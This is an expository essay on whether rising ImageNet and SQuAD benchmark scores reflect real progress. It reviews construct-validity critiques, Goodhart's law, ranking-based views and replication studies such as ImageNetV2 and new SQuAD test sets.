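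The editors had evidence beyond the two curves. In its 2021 edition, the AI Index described computer vision as "industrializing". Image recognition had gone from an expensive technology for specialised uses to an affordable one with many uses, and companies were putting more and more computing power into training vision systems. Google and Microsoft had also built BERT, the language model that took first place on SQuAD in October 2018, into their search engines. Their adoption of BERT would be surprising if its record had come only from learning the quirks of one dataset. It is good evidence that the method was useful, but weaker evidence about the scores, because nobody can tell from a two-point gain on SQuAD how much better a search engine will get.

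The gains also came on many tests at once. In May 2018 a group of researchers released GLUE, a set of nine language tasks with one combined score. Systems passed the score of non-expert humans in June 2019. The group had already released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and within five months a Google model came within about a point of the human score on it. Sam Bowman, whose group developed both, told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up". A flaw in one test might explain one rising score, but a dozen scores rising together are more likely to have a common cause, most obviously better methods. Bowman added, however, that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way".

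### Many benchmarks on one scale

Tests with different metrics need a common scale before anyone can draw them on one chart. The best-known version comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, who set the first score on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a company blog post that also gives the formula. The version many readers know is Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which multiplies the values by 100:

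position = 100 × (X − H) / |S − H|

X is a system's score and H is the human score. S, the starting point, is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a baseline F1 of 51.0 and a human F1 of 86.8 in 2016. The early system from Singapore with an F1 of 70.3 therefore stands at

100 × (70.3 − 86.8) / |51.0 − 86.8| = 100 × (−16.5) / 35.8 ≈ −46

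In other words, it had covered a little over half the distance from the baseline to the human score.

Because the units cancel, one chart can show results for handwriting, speech, images and text. The lines for newer benchmarks are steeper. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machines used to need decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely do it within a few years. According to Contextual AI, scientists and publications, including an article in *Science*, have since used the chart to show that progress is accelerating.

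The slope of each line depends strongly on the starting score, S, and the human score, H. Using Stanford's later human score of 91.2 moves the Singapore system from −46 to −52. Starting the line at 4.3 instead, the F1 for guessing a random phrase, would put the system at −20. SQuAD 2.0 had a much stronger baseline, with an F1 of 66.3 compared with a human score of 89.5, so each point of F1 moves its line by 4.3 units, compared with 2.8 on the original SQuAD. The newer lines are therefore steeper partly because their baselines are better. The choice of metric can also determine whether a system is above or below zero. When Microsoft's r-net+ passed the human score on exact match in January 2018, it stood at about +1 by exact match and about −7 by F1.

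Our World in Data's chart also relabels ImageNet as "Image recognition" and SQuAD 1.1 as "Reading comprehension", after a review of what each benchmark mainly tests. The new labels make the chart readable for people who have never heard of the datasets, but they presuppose that the scores measure these abilities, which is disputed. When the SQuAD 1.1 line crosses zero, the new label turns a result on one dataset into a claim about reading comprehension.

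Kiela and colleagues, who first drew the chart, used it instead to show how quickly fixed benchmarks stop being useful and to argue for Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions that the best current systems get wrong. They credited benchmarks as part of the reason "we can confidently say we have made great strides", but also wrote that the tests are "not adequate proxies" for the abilities researchers are after.

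Both benchmarks were still used as indicators in 2026. The main performance chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has eleven lines, including ImageNet top-5 accuracy and SQuAD 2.0. It uses a simpler scale, on which each year's best score is a percentage of the human score. This scale makes improvements near the top look small. When the best top-5 error on ImageNet fell by three quarters, from the human level of 5.1% to 1.2%, the line rose only from 100% to 104%, and a perfect score would be 105%. On Kiela and colleagues' scale, starting from the 2010 winner, the same system scores +17. The report also warns, in a section on the weaknesses of benchmarks, that strong performance on them "does not always translate to real-world utility".

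### From slopes to occupations

In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), Felten, Raj and Seamans, a computer scientist and two business-school researchers, used rising benchmark scores to estimate which occupations AI was affecting most. Their data came from *AI Progress Measurement* (2017), a collection of benchmark results by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The collection divides AI into 16 categories, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games.

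The team first calculated a rate of progress for each category. For image recognition, they measured progress on eight metrics with a logarithmic function of the error rate and combined the results into a single slope. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in error from 20% to 10% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, so gains on a nearly solved test still affect the slope. Image recognition got a slope of 0.230 and reading comprehension 0.189, behind only real-time video games at 0.271. Speech recognition got 0.081 and translation 0.009.

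Next, they drew up a matrix linking the 16 categories to 52 skills from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET also records how important and how prevalent each skill is in each occupation, and the team used these figures as weights. If g_c is the slope of category c, m_cs the strength of its link to skill s, and w_so the weight of that skill in occupation o, the method amounts to

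impact of AI on o = Σ_s w_so × Σ_c m_cs × g_c

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between occupations are meaningful. Airline pilots ranked as the most affected, followed by physicists and surgeons. Fashion and other models ranked last, just below telemarketers and locker-room attendants.

As a check, Felten and colleagues looked at which occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to redefine in 2018, on the assumption that AI changes the content of the jobs it affects. Three of the ten most affected occupations were due to be redefined, compared with none of the ten least affected. Across all occupations the correlation was 0.07, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. They found no significant link with employment and a weak negative link with wages, which they cautioned against overinterpreting.

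The three researchers called the matrix rudimentary because they had filled it in with their own estimates and help from some computer science PhD students. They made no claim about whether AI replaces the people in an affected occupation or helps them. Seven of the 16 categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, got a slope of zero because EFF had little or no record of past results. The estimates therefore partly reflect which abilities had well-kept benchmarks, and image recognition and reading had some of the best.

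Researchers have kept using this approach, although EFF has not updated the collection since 2017. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, published a version covering 2010 to 2015, which David Autor and co-authors used as one of three measures in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Felten, Raj and Seamans later developed a successor, AI Occupational Exposure, which Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) still used to rank occupations in *AI and Jobs*. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, returned to the original idea, using newer benchmarks and linking their trajectories to 52 abilities. Estimates built on such slopes need a strong form of the broad-progress view, in which the rate of improvement on the benchmarks matches the rate at which AI gains abilities that matter at work.

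### The case that the scores show skill at two datasets

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has an arbitrary set of rooms, such as one for carrots.

Raji and colleagues begin with the history of benchmarks. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA started requiring the projects it funded to compete on a shared task, with public training data and a neutral referee to do the scoring. The aim was to replace impressive talk with measured results. The tasks were concrete, such as transcribing speech, so anyone could check whether a test resembled the job the system was meant to do. "Recognising objects" and "understanding language" are not specific jobs, so there is nothing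 definite to compare a test with. Raji and colleagues think that using the old method for such goals has led benchmarks to support the inflated claims they once kept in check. They cite Microsoft, which in 2021 called a high score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

At the centre of the paper is the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. One can set out the argument in four premises and a conclusion:

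1. A benchmark score describes performance on one set of cases under one metric.
2. Terms like "object recognition" refer to abilities that cover far more cases than any dataset contains.
3. A score can stand for such an ability only if the cases represent it, which requires someone to have chosen them systematically or on the basis of a theory of the ability.
4. The makers of the best-known general benchmarks chose their cases largely by convenience.
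5. So a rising score on these benchmarks does not show that the general ability is rising.

Raji and colleagues focus mostly on the fourth premise. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which other researchers had built for a different purpose. Its photographs come from the web. Of those in the 2011 version whose country researchers could determine, 45% were from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Image searches in Hindi bring up quite different pictures for "wedding" and "spice". GLUE's developers asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward file formats.

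The argument applies easily to SQuAD, which the paper doesn't discuss. SQuAD's passages all come from Wikipedia, and its answers are all spans of text from those passages. Kiela and colleagues, who used the same format for one of their tasks, wrote that they did not consider the format representative even of answering questions about a given text.

The third premise is the most open to challenge, because test scores can track an ability even when the questions aren't a representative sample of it. A vocabulary quiz covers a tiny and rather arbitrary part of a language, yet people who do well on it usually read well too. Scores on ImageNet's dog breeds might track general object recognition in the same way. That is an empirical question, and no analysis of how the team chose the categories can settle it. Without the third premise, the argument shows only that nobody should assume ImageNet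 measures general object recognition until someone has checked.

Raji and colleagues also make an argument that does not need that premise. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom might require 99% or more. Whether 91% on ImageNet is good enough therefore depends on what the system is for, and ImageNet isn't tied to any particular use.

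They want researchers to keep using benchmarks, but only for well-defined tasks. They do not want larger ones, since adding tasks to a benchmark meant to cover everything does not bring it closer to that goal. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as sets of test items designed around specific skills, close study of a system's errors, and experiments that remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes.

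### Validity as a chain of inferences

A recent restatement is less sweeping and easier to test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where validity belongs to a conclusion that someone draws from a test rather than to the test itself. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores alone support very little. The question is which assumptions a given conclusion needs and how good the evidence for them is.

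Concluding from ImageNet scores that machines have become better at image classification takes three steps. The first goes from the test images to other images of the same kind. It requires that developers did not fit their systems to the test data, that the images are independent draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. The second goes from ImageNet to other image datasets. It requires that scores stay similar when the data or the classes change, and that scores under one metric are informative about scores under others. The third goes from datasets to the task itself. This step is partly conceptual, because it requires that the classes, the pictures and the metric capture what people mean by classifying images. A failure at any step can undermine the conclusion, even if the other two hold.

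Freiesleben and Zezulka judge the first step well supported, though they have some concern about repeated use of the test data. They find the second weak for absolute scores and the third plausible within limits. One of those limits is the top-5 metric. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", but none if its five guesses omit the label and include two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

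### What happens when a score becomes a target

Another argument for the narrow-skill view is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. This argument would apply even to a perfectly designed test.

A simple model shows how this could happen on a benchmark. Suppose each variant of a system has the score

score = a + e

where a is real ability and e is everything that helps only on this test, including luck. A laboratory tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score. It would like to select for a, but it can only see the sum. If a and e vary independently and to the same degree, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical variant comes from e. Other laboratories build on the winner and repeat the process, so e can accumulate over the years. Adaptive overfitting is one form of this. Another is a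 preference for designs that happen to suit photographs with a single object in the middle.

Raji and colleagues are at least as worried about how benchmarks affect what researchers pay attention to. In the 1960s, when chess was the leading test of machine intelligence, many researchers concentrated on searching deep trees of possible moves and neglected other problems. They also quote a complaint from 1995 that benchmark chasing let people publish "dull papers" on small variations of existing methods.

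However, the law gives no rate at which a measure decays. Thousands of researchers have targeted ImageNet since 2010. If e had come to dominate, the methods that won on ImageNet should have been of little use for anything else. That is hard to reconcile with how convolutional networks, BERT's counterparts in vision, spread throughout the field.

### The case for trusting the order and not the level

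Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, begins *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) with the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including Goodhart's law and the failure of results to transfer to the real world. He accepts them all in an essay with the same title on the institute's website. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away, but they put it on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. Benchmarks should therefore have failed, yet Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

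His explanation is that a benchmark is useful for how it ranks systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy on a second dataset is always 1.1 times the accuracy on the first, minus 20 points. Systems that score 70% and 80% on the first would score 57% and 68% on the second. Their scores would fall by 13 and 12 points, but the better system would still rank higher. The ranking stays the same whenever a higher score on one dataset goes with a higher score on the other. Recht and colleagues reported roughly this pattern for newly collected ImageNet-style photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), as did Salaudeen and Hardt for a deliberately different dataset in *ImageNot* (2024).

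For most of what researchers do with a benchmark, they need only the ranking of models. To decide whether to adopt a new design, they need a reliable comparison with the old one. Other teams adopted residual connections from Microsoft's 2015 entry but had no further use for its error rate of 3.57%. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion. Absolute ImageNet scores don't carry over to other datasets, but rankings mostly do, so they regard ImageNet as a reasonable instrument for tracking engineering progress.

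This position relies on rankings alone, which show that the 2017 winner was better than the 2010 winner, but not by how much, or whether 2012 was a bigger step than 2015. Rankings therefore don't support the slopes that Felten and colleagues calculated. However, *ImageNot* also found that the relative improvements of successive designs were strongly correlated on the two datasets. If that holds generally, the shape of the ImageNet curve is informative even though its height is not.

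Rankings are also useful only if the test can still separate the systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares the spread among the top models on a benchmark with the statistical uncertainty of their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the spread was 11.4 points and exceeded the uncertainty. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the spread was only 0.3 times the uncertainty, so the order meant almost nothing. Top models can be hard to tell apart even when their scores are far from perfect, as on LiveBench, another benchmark, where the leaders scored about 79%. The differences at the top of the SQuAD 2.0 ranking and between the ImageNet records of 2022 and early 2023 are also small enough to be luck.

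Hardt doubts that rankings remain as reliable for today's language models. These models learn from huge collections of web text, and nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of its text resembles a given test. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. SQuAD's entrants shared their training questions but not the other text they had learned from, so their ranking is a better guide to which system was best than to which design was best. Hardt also worries about scores that combine many tasks, because adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest. ImageNet and SQuAD avoid that problem because each has only one task.

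### Where the three views disagree

New test data is the most direct way to distinguish the views. If years of competition have fitted the methods to the old test sets, gains should shrink or vanish on new images and questions. If the ranking view is right, scores may fall, but the methods should stay in the same order. If the broad-progress view is right, most of the improvement should also remain.

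The comparison with people matters mainly to the broad-progress view, because human performance is set at zero on the best-known chart and at 100% in the AI Index. If the published human figures are poor estimates, those charts lack a reliable reference point, but Hardt's rankings of systems would be unaffected.

Wrong or incomplete answer keys could weaken all three views. They limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly, and they make it unclear whether a system that gains the last few points is getting better at the task or at reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

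Even with new data and correct answers, a system might be right for the wrong reasons. Raji and colleagues object partly for this reason, since a system that relies on a photograph's background has not learned to recognise the object. A ranking of methods could still be valid if all the systems used such shortcuts to a similar degree.

The vocabulary-quiz reply to Raji and colleagues depends on how systems perform on other tasks and in practical use. Arbitrary classes can still be informative if systems that do better on them also do better at reading medical scans or answering real users' questions.

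Finally, the views differ on what the curves can predict. The estimates for occupations and the steep lines on the common scale can lead people to extend the curves. On the narrow-skill view, an extended line predicts only a score on the same dataset. On the ranking view, one can expect at most that the next record holder will be better than the last, and the curves don't indicate when it will arrive or what it will be able to do.

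## Whether the gains hold on newly collected images and questions

Classification systems score about 11 to 14 points lower on new photographs gathered by ImageNet's own procedure than on the old ones, but later systems keep their whole lead over earlier ones. Scores fall by only a point or two on new SQuAD questions about Wikipedia. The gains therefore hold despite years of competition on the same test data, though the narrow-skill view might suggest otherwise. The size of the ImageNet drop is harder to interpret, and much of it came from how researchers picked the new photographs.

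### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues repeated the steps that had produced the original validation set. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the ImageNet team had, with several queries per class. They took only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because cars and mobile phones have changed since ImageNet began. Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the candidates in grids of 48, following the original instructions.

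At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a single whippet will get close to 1, and a whippet half hidden behind a sofa might get 0.6. The team had mixed pictures from the old validation set into the grids, so it could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, it chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had a similar distribution to those of the old ones, and it removed wrong labels by hand. The result is ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images. Each image has only one recorded label, so the set shares ImageNet's problem with photographs that fit several labels.

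The team then tested more than 60 systems from a decade of research. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for some of them. Fisher vectors are a hand-designed method from before AlexNet, and PNASNet was the most accurate system in the test.

| System | Old images | New images | Drop | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
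| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23, 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30, 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which puts one of the best systems of 2018 barely above the competition winner of 2013. Yet the order of the systems hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation between the two scores well:

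new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 points on the new ones, slightly less than the 29.3 points the line predicts. Progress measured on ImageNetV2 would have looked just as steep, but accuracy would have started and ended about 11 or 12 points lower.

### Where the lost points could have gone

Recht and colleagues split the drop into parts. Let S be the old test set and D the unlimited supply of similar images that S is a sample of. Let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test set. For any one system,

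acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The difference between S and D is the adaptivity gap, which is how much fitting systems to the particular test images has inflated their scores. The difference between D and D′ is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new supply of images is harder than the old. The difference between D′ and S′ is due to chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, the chance of a score shifting by more than two points this way is below one in ten thousand, so sampling cannot explain a drop of eleven points.

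Separating the other two gaps requires comparing many systems from different years. Later systems come from more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should show more adaptive overfitting if it is a serious problem. If half of every gain since AlexNet had been specific to the old images, PNASNet would have beaten AlexNet by only 13 points on the new ones, and the slope of new scores against old ones would have been 0.5. With complete overfitting, scores on the new images would have stopped rising. The measured slope was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19.

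The team ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. It takes little compute to work with, and researchers have probably tuned their models to it even more. The slope was 1.69. The best system lost only three points, and one of the weakest lost more than twelve. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop comes mainly from the distribution gap.

They noted that their experiment cannot rule out one kind of overfitting. If reuse of the test set had inflated every score by the same amount, the line would have moved down without changing its slope. This seems unlikely for ImageNet, because AlexNet would have had to overfit as much in 2012 as its successors did after six more years of competition.

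### How much the choice of pictures matters

The team built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. For one, it accepted any picture with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For the other, it took the ten pictures in each class that workers had selected most often. It again checked all the labels by hand.

| How the team chose the new images | Mean selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
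|---|---|---|---|
| To match the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The choice of pictures changed average accuracy by 14 points, even though all three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes. That is about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks after AlexNet. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how clear and typical its pictures are.

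Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They rebuilt ImageNet's classes by searching web images by caption alone, and systems trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new images. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers having chosen pictures by looking at them, which favours stereotypical views of an object. A caption search avoids this bias because the caption leaves out most of what is in the picture.

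If the new images are simply harder, why do the scores fall along such a neat line? Recht and colleagues offer a small model as an illustration. Every system has a skill s and every image a difficulty τ. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a system's accuracy on that set is

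accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill. The converted scores on any two test sets therefore lie on a straight line, and the systems rank in the same order on both. The real scores also fit a line better after the conversion than before.

Under the model, if the new images are harder by a fixed amount and otherwise equally varied, every system should lose the same amount on the converted scale. AlexNet's two accuracies in the table convert to 0.16 and −0.15, a loss of 0.31. ResNet-152 loses 0.34 and PNASNet 0.36. These losses are close, so a single shift in difficulty accounts for most of the pattern. The same shift lowers accuracy by more percentage points near 50% than near 80%, because the S-curve is steepest in the middle. A harder test set would therefore produce a slope above 1 even without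 overfitting.

The slope is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because mild overfitting could lower it slightly and still leave it above 1. If PNASNet had lost only 0.31, as AlexNet did, it would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point difference could be due to overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

### Noise in the workers' votes

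Recht and colleagues matched the new pictures to the old ones by selection frequency so that the two sets would be equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed.

They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same ten-flip records as the rigged ones, but they will land heads half the time when flipped again.

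A selection frequency based on ten workers' votes is a noisy measurement. The Flickr candidates were mostly poor, whereas the ImageNet team had already filtered its pictures for quality. So a Flickr picture with eight votes out of ten is more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a mediocre one that got more votes than it usually would. Matching the two sets on measured votes therefore lets in too many Flickr pictures whose votes overstate their quality.

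In a simplified version, the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each picture, the true frequencies in the matched set follow the mixture

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr pool

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share is still 9%.

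Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, with old and new pictures in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, so the new pictures went from an apparent lead of two points to a deficit of 4.5. Both figures probably rose because Engstrom and colleagues screened and paid their workers differently. To check that these changes had not caused the deficit, they reanalyzed the raw votes from Recht and colleagues. When they matched pictures using only five votes each, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

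They then estimated how systems would do on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting by the 40 votes shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This still under-corrects, because 40 votes are also noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that measures how the estimate changes when one voter is left out and extrapolates from there, gave 4.6 points. A fitted statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last two methods make different assumptions and roughly agree, so unequal selection frequencies probably caused more than half of the drop, and perhaps 70%.

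The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The new slope no longer supports the argument that models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, but it is still evidence against severe overfitting. Even with a slope of 0.92, the bottom of that range, only about 2 of the 26 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet would be specific to the old images.

Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting and how much from other differences. One possible cause is that two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, had to approve the old pictures, while only the later group had to approve the new ones. Variation among workers, which the researchers' model leaves out, may also account for some of the 3.6 points.

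### New questions for SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, could run more than 100 SQuAD entries on questions nobody had seen, because entrants had submitted their programs. They kept each program's original settings. They also obtained the code that SQuAD's makers had used and kept the same instructions, time per task and pay, adjusted for inflation. For one test set, they took 48 new articles from SQuAD's list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using the versions from around June 2016.

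The researchers used the same procedure to build three more test sets from 2015 *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Several of them also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500. They scored an F1 of 95.1 on SQuAD's validation set. The table shows how far scores fell on each new set, and the slope of the line relating systems' new scores to their old ones.

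| New test set | Questions | Average drop for systems, F1 | Drop for people, F1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, 95% of the systems scored within 2.7 points of their old scores. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, but the slope of new scores against old ones was 0.92, so differences between systems tended to be smaller on the new questions. BiDAF, an early attention system, went from 77.2 to 76.5, and the newer XLNet went from 95.1 to 92.3. XLNet's lead shrank from 17.9 points to 15.8, which is the kind of change overfitting would cause.

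The best reason to doubt that three years of tuning to SQuAD's test set caused the drop is that the human score fell by as much as XLNet's, and the researchers who answered the questions had done no such tuning. A more likely cause is that the new reference answers are slightly less consistent, which most lowers the scores of people and models that get nearly every answer right.

Miller and colleagues also compared scores on SQuAD's public validation set with scores on its hidden test set. The two agree closely, with a slope of 0.97, except for three systems that fall far from the line and whose developers had trained them on the validation questions. The comparison can therefore reveal severe overfitting.

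Models did much worse on other kinds of text. BERT had an F1 of 92.7 on SQuAD but 80.8 on the Amazon reviews, where people scored 92.1. The team examined whether the drop could be explained by the types of answer, by how differently the question and passage were worded, or by the reasoning required. About 20% of questions on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews required outside knowledge to connect the wording of the question to that of the passage, compared with 8% on SQuAD, but none of these differences explained more than a small part of the drop.

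Progress on SQuAD carried over to the Amazon reviews. From BiDAF to XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet, F1 rose by 17.7 points on SQuAD and by 29.5 on the reviews. The skill-and-difficulty model predicts a similar pattern for any harder test, because the weaker system drops to a steeper part of the curve. Still, the gain on the reviews shows that systems were learning more than the style of Wikipedia.

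However, one high-ranking system, XLNet, lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times* questions, far more than systems with similar SQuAD scores. Training on more datasets sometimes helped. Delphi, trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering sets, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon text, but many other systems trained on multiple datasets did no better than expected from their SQuAD scores.

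### Why so much reuse did so little harm

Other benchmarks give similar results. According to Miller and colleagues, a replication of MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits, found no adaptive overfitting, and a review of many contests on the Kaggle platform found little or none. Statistical theory gives less reason to expect so little overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the problem. Suppose someone fixes k systems before seeing any test scores. With n test cases, the probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

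2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For a million systems tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, we can be 95% confident that no score is off by more than 1.3 points. Testing many systems does little harm as long as nobody uses earlier scores to develop later systems.

The formula no longer applies once people learn from earlier scores. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a competitor could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score well above 50% on that test set, even though the competitor never looked at the questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

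Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard posts a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see its score improve at most about a hundred times, however often it submits, so it learns very little about the hidden answers. The largest possible error in the posted score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions and shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases.

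Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers follow a rule like this without intending to, because they build on a new method only when it clearly beats the old one. They also suggest that the systems are too similar for selection to do much damage. Laboratories train their networks on the same images by much the same procedure, and the networks make many of the same mistakes. The experiment gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

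The Ladder explanation applies best to the competition years, when winners often led by several points. It gives less reason to trust ImageNet gains in 2022, when a tenth of a point was enough for a record. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows that gains of that size can easily come from chance. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random numbers used in training. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs passed 95%.

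Then Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A laboratory that trains a network many times and reports the best run can therefore raise its score by half a point with a network that is hardly any better. Jordan estimated that real differences between repeated runs are about as small on ImageNet. This overfitting probably affects the order of the latest record holders, but it is far too small to explain a rise of 26 points.

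### Retraining the same methods on other data

The tests so far measure whether a trained system works on new data. Most researchers who read a benchmark paper want to take the method and retrain it on their own data. A network trained on Wikipedia may do badly on product reviews even if its design is the best one to train on product reviews.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, took 20 methods from 2016 to 2020, trained each one separately on each of 32 question-answering benchmarks, and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

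τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.84 means that two benchmarks put the two methods in the same order in about 175 of them.

Agreement between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions was 0.84. NaturalQuestions is an important test because its questions come from search logs and were written by people who had not just read the answer. SQuAD's agreement was 0.87 with a set of questions about news articles, 0.92 with one that requires combining several facts, and 0.77 with one that requires arithmetic. The rankings also agreed well when Liu and colleagues looked only at methods with pretraining or only at those without it, so the agreement does not come only from the large advantage of pretraining. Cutting SQuAD's training set from 88,000 questions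 to 20,000 barely changed the ranking.

On bAbI, a set of program-generated puzzles about a toy world, the ranking of models had little relation to SQuAD's. But the team also built artificial benchmarks without natural language whose rankings agreed closely with SQuAD's. This confirms that the ranking is robust, but it also means that agreement between rankings is poor evidence that a benchmark measures reading, since a test with nothing to read can produce the same order.

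*ImageNot* applies the idea of retraining to images. ImageNetV2 has the same classes, source and labelling procedure as ImageNet, and Recht and colleagues tested systems that had learned from ImageNet's own training images. Any of these similarities could have kept the ranking stable, so Salaudeen and Hardt removed them all. They chose 1,000 WordNet classes unrelated to ImageNet's and used software to pick 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with the class definition, without anyone checking the labels. ImageNet and ImageNot look so different that a network could identify which one an image came from 97% of the time.

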